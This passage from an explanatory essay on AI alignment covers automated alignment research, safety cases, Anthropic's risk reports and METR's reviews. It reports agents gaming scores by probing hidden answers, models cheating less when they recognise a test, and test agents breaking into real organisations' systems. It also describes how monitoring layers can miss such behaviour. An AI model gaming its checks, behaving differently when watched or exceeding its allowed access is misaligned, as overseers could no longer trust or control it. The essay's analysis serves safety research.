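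"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also names two ways in which the real problem may be harder than the one it tested. First, a future model will have read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it could learn to imitate its human teachers' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a small model's. Second, GPT-4 had read the work of people who could already do the test tasks well, which may have made its knowledge easy to bring out, whereas no text contains examples of superhuman work.

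Another difficulty is that the measure can't be calculated for questions beyond human ability, because the strong ceiling requires right answers, which people won't have. The student models in the experiment also had no incentive to give worse answers than they could. OpenAI noted in its 2023 plan that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training, and a high score in this experiment would not show whether the method would still work then.

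### AI agents as alignment researchers

In 2026 Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, and four others gave the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The teacher and student were small models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Their task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

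Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

This is an impressive result, but 0.97 probably overstates how good the agents' methods were. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing their prediction on a single question and seeing whether the score rose. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so they didn't need the teacher. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent cheating but had not predicted any of these tricks.

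The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. Even so, a method that looks nearly perfect on a small model may help very little on a large one.

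Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader and more careful study in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Each method the agents tried got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.

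The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which makes it hard to get a high score while neglecting some of the tests. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

On all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

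Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing how well they worked, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the one that scored highest. A better reason to use agents is that they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

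Anthropic adds that the tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks. The second caveat matters because Anthropic's earlier work found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other ways.

People chose the problems and the tests in both studies. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined how agents create new tests and found that people still played a central role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at locating the point where another agent had cheated. So agents may be excellent at improving a score that people have defined, but poor at deciding what to measure or noticing that the score has become meaningless.

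### What researchers expect from automated AI research

The reply depends on AI doing AI research, which many researchers consider a danger in itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits* gives a lower figure from the same study, saying that 14 of the 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both figures are majorities, but the interviewees were not a typical group, since Field and colleagues had looked for people who worked on the subject and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part.

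Most interviewees expected AI to start as a tool that speeds up programming, then become a collaborator that handles parts of a project, and finally run whole research projects alone. One professor predicted that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process. This would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on people to check the research, because companies would be under the most pressure to drop those checks when AI was doing the most work.

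Academics were more sceptical than company staff that this would lead to explosive growth, in which each AI system builds a better successor faster than the last. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the divide. Company researchers have seen unreleased models exceed expectations, people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Only the first explanation is a reason for outsiders to move towards the companies' view.

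The divide was only partial. At some point in their interviews, 16 of the 25 interviewees expressed doubt that improvements would be self-reinforcing. Only 14 of the 25 had never worked at one of the leading companies, so at least two of the doubters had.

Field wrote that by August 2026, AI systems had passed several of the milestones that interviewees had suggested watching. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched the best human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A system built by the Japanese company Sakana had produced workshop papers that passed peer review. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had built an agent that repeatedly changes a model's training code, tests the result and decides whether to keep the change. People already trust the marking schemes, referees and test scores used to judge these achievements, but alignment research often has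 no trusted way to judge its results.

### The circularity objection

If people can't tell whether a highly capable AI system is aligned, it is hard to see how they could trust its research on alignment. A misaligned system could sabotage the work, and people would have to solve much of the original problem to rule that out.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer objects in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people hand over the work completely, building the AI researcher is the last alignment work they do, and everything afterwards depends on whether they did it well. Conitzer favours getting some help from AI, but thinks relying on it to keep people safe would be a desperate gamble.

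Defenders can answer that people don't need to trust an AI system that does research if they can check its work. Checking work is often much easier than producing it. A programmer may need a day to find the cause of a fault but only a minute to confirm it once someone has pointed it out. People could also have the checking done in stages, as in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, with each AI system checking a slightly better one.

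*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on AI systems to solve the problem could fail even if none of them attempts sabotage. All four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original proposal for debate. The paper distinguishes between crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, and fuzzy tasks, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

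Alignment research includes many questions that researchers can't safely test directly. For example, nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important just to see whether it betrays people. Researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the system they care about.

They must then combine the evidence, and they can reach a badly wrong conclusion even if every piece is sound. Suppose a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about six in a million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model can tell when it is being tested, and that it then passes every test. Its chance of passing all ten is now about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. An AI researcher that wrongly assumed the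 tests were independent could report the lower figure even if it had made no mistake in any single test.

People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why the errors could be harder to spot in research done by AI systems. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, so a thousand AI studies may provide much less independent evidence than they seem to. Some mistakes may also be ones that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

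Physicists believed for decades in the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments corrected them. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes because researchers can try again. In alignment, the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned system. When applied to very powerful systems, this is the strongest part of the argument, but it is weaker for today's systems, whose failures people have usually been able to notice and fix.

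### Where checking is cheap

Mathematics is the best case for the claim that checking is easier than producing. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows from the ones before. An AI system can write the proof instead, and it doesn't matter whether the system is honest or how it found the argument. Unless the checking program has a bug, it will reject any invalid step, even if the proof is millions of lines long and nobody understands it.

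People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. An AI system could prove a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but defines one of its terms differently. Reading the statement and its definitions carefully is usually far easier than reading the proof.

Proofs in ordinary language are much riskier than formally checked ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite work on AI proofs that were convincing but false. The advantage comes from the formal check, so mathematical work without one doesn't have it.

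This approach could help with parts of the control problem. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on one small component that engineers could check, and an AI system might write that component along with a machine-checked proof that it works. But nobody knows how to state "this model will not try to take power" as a theorem about the billions of numbers inside a language model. People don't even agree on what to guarantee. Conitzer describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions for letting AI systems build their own successors. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

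An automatic score isn't as good as a proof checker, because it measures something people hope will correlate with the claim being true instead of testing the claim itself. Scoring was instant and easy in the weak-to-strong experiment, and the agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

### Shadow evaluations

Most research has no proof checker and can't be reduced to a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two research teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. They gave an agent the main question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. One or more of the original authors, who knew the question extremely well, then reviewed the agent's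 paper.

One question was about how to control a language model's persona, and the other was about how one kind of model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to use AI models, and additional money for chips.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help except with one software fault. They had also started with ideas similar to the human researchers', but they abandoned the most promising ones after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and broke the page limit.

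The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same flaws as the human authors. This seems to give only limited support to the claim that checking is easier than producing, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The agents also used the criticism poorly, adding caveats rather than rethinking their approach and giving too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers.

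The human reviewers gave clear verdicts, but they were the best available checkers because they had already spent months researching the same questions. Ordinary expert review is much less reliable. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If AI systems begin to produce alignment research on questions that no person has worked on, people will have to judge it with something closer to ordinary review.

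Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers included Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, so the result suited their views. But the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, and the agents' main weakness, which was judgement rather than technical skill, could shrink quickly. Better papers would make the reviewers' job harder, because subtle errors take more work to find than obvious ones.

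Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This supports the reply, because an honest researcher with poor judgement is much easier to supervise than a dishonest one, even if the dishonest one has better judgement.

### Measuring whether people keep up

However good AI systems' research is, people can rely on it only if they check enough of it. Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. They treat the capacity for oversight separately, because a company may have the staff and tools to check its AI systems' work and still not do it.

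Suppose a team's work needs 100 hours of review a week and gets 80. AI agents then triple the team's output, so it needs 300 hours. The agents also free people from routine coding and help with reviews, which raises review to the equivalent of 200 hours. The team now does two and a half times as much review as before, but the weekly shortfall has grown from 20 hours to 100.

Automation could also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed records, can be monitored all day, and may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But people who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

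Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures to track these changes. Companies could record how researchers divide their time, which decisions they leave to AI, and what their agents are allowed to do. They could look back at known faults to see how long each went unnoticed and which reviews missed it. They could also tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether their usual checks catch the sabotage. But a company can't determine from these measures alone when to stop. If faults take twice as long to find as they did last year, someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

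Comprehension audits are meant to provide such a stopping point. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and have a good understanding of the main results. If they fail, they must stop developing that piece of work, and hold back any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company would have to withdraw earlier releases.

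Auditors can check a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If nobody properly understands one in ten of a company's projects, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of those. Audits are much worse at finding rare problems. If one project in a thousand contains sabotage, a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including it. Even then, the people being questioned might not know about the sabotage.

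Audits would slow a company down, and it could fall behind if its competitors didn't adopt them too. Audits are also only a proposal so far. According to the paper, no known published safety scheme requires a leading company to show that its people understand their AI research before they continue it.

The proposal requires the least understanding of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does, although control depends most on understanding these things. Staff would have to explain only what is generally known about them in the industry, because nobody can yet do much better. A team could therefore pass its audit by explaining exactly how it trained a model, without knowing what goals the model had learned.

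## The reply that systems will be tested and watched

A company that doesn't know what goals its model has learned can still test the model before release, limit what it can access and watch what it does afterwards. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed expected testing to catch the problem. But the leading AI companies no longer rely on testing alone, and plan to combine several layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

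### What the companies plan to do

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues, sets out Google DeepMind's two proposed lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, with AI helping people judge its work, for example through debate. The second is to assume that the training may have failed, and to treat the model like an employee the company doesn't fully trust, with limited access and regular checks.

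OpenAI and Anthropic plan to use much the same layers.

| Layer | What it should catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities, and bad behaviour in realistic situations | The model may behave differently in real use |
| Training | Bad tendencies, before they lead to harm | Graders can correct only what they notice |
| Interpretability | Bad reasons behind good-looking answers | Researchers can read only part of what happens inside a model |
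| Restriction | Harm by a model that has already gone wrong | Someone has to set the limits correctly, and they make the model less useful |
| Monitoring | Harmful actions that the other layers missed | The monitor has to recognise the harm, and in time |

Tests do find problems. In simulations of high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found leading models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, and mislabelling records to influence what happened next.

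Interpretability means working out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it. In principle, researchers could use it to identify a model that behaves well only because it expects a reward, which they couldn't do by watching its behaviour alone. They can already find internal patterns that correspond to particular ideas, but they can't yet determine a model's goals from them. Shah and colleagues therefore treat interpretability mainly as a way to strengthen the other layers of defence.

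Restriction and monitoring are closer to ordinary computer security. Companies run agents in closed environments and withhold permissions the agents don't need. Other AI models read records of what the agents did, often including their written reasoning, and pass the most worrying cases to people. Some checks block an action before it takes effect, but much of the monitoring happens afterwards. This delay does little harm if the damage builds slowly, as when research gets slightly worse over months, but it is much more serious if the action can't be undone.

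The layers can also interfere with each other. If a company uses what its monitors find to train the model, the model may learn to hide bad behavior from the monitors rather than to behave better.

The companies have made different promises about when they will act. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, and during development for models with "Critical" abilities. The DeepMind paper is a research plan and makes no such commitments. Anthropic once promised to stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, but it no longer promises to do so unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

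All three plans work much better if AI improves gradually. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities won't jump suddenly unless computing power and research effort also jump. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to learn how to make later systems safe by releasing a series of steadily more useful ones. It is reasonable to assume gradual progress, but that does not guarantee people much time. If AI agents speed up research tenfold, ten years of gradual progress could happen in one.

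The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. No company got more than a D on existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling highly capable systems. The grades depend on what the institute chose to measure and what companies had published by then, and Anthropic has published a great deal since.

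### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The nuclear and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. Their main advantage over a list of test results is that critics can see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest.

Suppose a firm wants an AI agent to run its payroll. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

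- **Inability:** the agent isn't capable of a fraud that would ruin the firm.
- **Control:** it may be capable of one, but the bank's limits and a second signature would prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could get away with fraud, but it wouldn't try.
- **Deference:** a more trustworthy AI adviser has judged the agent safe.

The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it weakens as models improve. An argument from control lasts longer, until the agent can do things that the designers of its limits did not foresee. An argument from trustworthiness could in theory hold at any level of ability, but it is much harder to support. An argument from deference relies on an AI adviser, which must then be shown to be trustworthy itself. Plans to have AI systems do alignment research have the same problem.

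### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

Anthropic has written arguments of this kind about its own models since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, put it at "low". The 2026 report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

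The section on misalignment covers models that use their access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, from putting too little effort into safety work to undermining the decisions of a major government.

The argument has eight steps:

1. The models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence that Anthropic would find. For instance, they are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down.
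2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm. Its models do misbehave, but they seem to do it to finish their tasks.
3. Severe misalignment that appears in many situations, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic would probably have seen it in tests, in training or in earlier models.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out. Its expected harm is still low, partly because current models would struggle to carry out a catastrophic plan.
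5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment or from the kind limited to particular situations. A model would need several attempts to succeed, and monitoring would catch at least one.
6. Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from the widespread kind.
7. The eight routes to harm cover the dangers well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

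Steps 2 to 6 supply the factors in a simple sum. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic gives ratings rather than numbers, but invented numbers show how much depends on the first step. Suppose there is a 1% chance of severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that 40% of the harm would get past Anthropic's defences. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%. If the models can hide what they are doing, a clean record is much weaker evidence and the defences are worse. The chance of unnoticed misalignment might then be 10%, and the share of harm that gets past the defences 90%, which gives 9%. That is 22.5 times higher, because one mistaken assumption affected both factors. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its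 other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

The fifth step also depends on how many attempts a model needs. If monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, but only a 30% chance of catching a model that needs a single attempt.

In his response, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz questions whether dangerous behaviour would stand out from the lesser misconduct that Anthropic already tolerates. He rejects the sixth step outright because widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed has by definition already got past the tests and monitors, and he sees little reason to expect the same defences to stop the harm. This seems right to me, although "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

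He also thinks the scope is too narrow. Anthropic does not count honest mistakes or careless work as misalignment. But much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing a task, and it included damage to OpenAI's own training process.

Anthropic counts a piece of a model's reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and if it could affect what the model does. Anthropic says this understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet. The definition is sensible, but it means that nobody can currently measure how much misalignment there is.

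Anthropic thought its eight claims would probably support a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. It also disclosed several lapses it could have kept quiet about. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse that the company had not noticed. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this openness and agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, but he would lean towards calling the risk "medium".

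### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the low rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

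METR accepted an argument from inability but was not convinced by the arguments from control and trustworthiness. Its doubt about detection is the more serious criticism, because several of Anthropic's steps rely on having looked for severe misalignment and found none. That result offers little reassurance if the methods used might miss severe misalignment when it is present.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic had already conceded some of the same points. It says in its report's list of limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

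An argument from inability depends on measuring ability reliably, which is getting harder. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about what to prioritise in an open-ended task.

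Anthropic has a harder test, based on technical problems that its staff had solved. Anthropic removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3% of the remaining problems, and Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI will speed up its own development. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had planned to complete several safeguards by the time its models reached that threshold, including much stronger security, central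 records of all critical AI development work, and alignment assessments that make real use of interpretability. If the July models had crossed it, Anthropic missed its own deadline for any safeguard it had not finished by July.

METR had more access for that work, but readers can't check much of what it found. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason to keep them secret, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

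METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests. A company can thus reach the right conclusion from a poor argument, but people can't count on that continuing as the models improve.

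### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Passing a test is good evidence that a model is aligned only if a misaligned model would probably fail it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that aligned models always pass a certain test while misaligned ones fail it 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 1%.

Now suppose that a misaligned model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves perfectly when it does. It will pass 82% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of misalignment only from 10% to about 8%, so the test is almost useless, even though a pass looks the same as before.

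In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. Given one record of a test and one of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. In an experiment described in Anthropic's August report, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards, then gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, and its written reasoning often showed that it was holding back because the test rewarded restraint. Before this training, the same change in wording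 made no significant difference to the model.

The researchers deliberately made this model pursue rewards, so released models may not behave the same way. But the result shows that a model can learn this behaviour without anyone teaching it to deceive testers. A developer who saw only the results of the labelled test would have thought the model behaved much better than it did.

Interpretability offers a partial remedy. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had found internal patterns connected with recognising tests. When it suppressed them, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, though they remained fairly rare. If researchers have found most of the relevant patterns, they can use this method to estimate how much a model's good results depend on its recognising the test.

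Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments, and it has other evidence, such as trial use inside the company. METR (2026) had already raised the problem of test awareness in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz objects that the important question is how far this awareness would undermine the assessment of a dangerously misaligned model, which would have the most reason to use it. An average over well-behaved models could be very misleading.

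The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In February, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. They recommended combining several safeguards because none was reliable alone.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

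In July 2026 the tests themselves caused harm. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model may do something harmful because it believes that nothing in a test is real, whereas the usual worry is that it will behave well because it recognises the test.

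That can't explain a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Both explanations can be partly true, because the error gave the models the opportunity, but what they did with it is still evidence about how they behave.

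The incidents are also evidence about monitoring. Anthropic found the first three only after OpenAI's incident, when it searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious as the four.

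The larger search offers reassurance that such incidents were uncommon. But nobody at Anthropic noticed for about seven months that a model had broken into a real system. This weakens the parts of the August argument that rely on the company noticing serious misbehaviour, though the break-in happened during tests, and Anthropic monitors everyday internal work more thoroughly.

The disclosures led to some changes. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and said it was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Anthropic notified the affected organisations and widened its searches. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

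### What insiders said in autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His complaint, according to Chivers (2026) in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, was that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible AI company and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first.

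Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

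Hubinger and Pachocki gave these warnings under their own names. They are responsible for much of the work that is supposed to close the gap, and both have strong financial reasons to say that it is going well. A sceptic could answer that such warnings also advertise how powerful a company's products are. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that technology companies often call for rules in public and lobby against them in private, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

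Amodei also called for AI development to slow down in an essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so he wanted companies to be able to verify each other's promises. Each would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. Amodei compared this to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the banks, and said Anthropic would do it whatever its rivals did.

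Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun letting staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, analyse risks from inside the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their analysis, but it can still remove confidential details, as it did in November.

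Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR is small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to refuse the audit.

METR called Anthropic's report inadequate, which counts against the suggestion that METR is too friendly to criticise. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Unlike bank supervisors, who can order a bank to change what it is doing, METR can only publish its opinion, which is useless unless somebody with power over the company acts on it.

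The US government showed little interest in a general slowdown that September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not. Amodei answered critics of Anthropic's pace by saying that a company can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is among the leaders. That may be true, but Coxon was objecting to the same reasoning, since any company that accepts it will always have a reason to keep going.

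Both companies also have strong models that the public can't use. Anthropic keeps Model 2 for its own work. Axios reported that in September OpenAI revealed an unreleased model more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out days earlier.

Keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe. In its August report, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm more likely from use of its models inside the company, where they help to build their successors, than from customers' use. Tests before release come too late to prevent harm from internal use. Anthropic now also reviews its models before using them widely itself, and it first tried Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. But these early reviews are much shorter than pre-release reviews and rely mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model.
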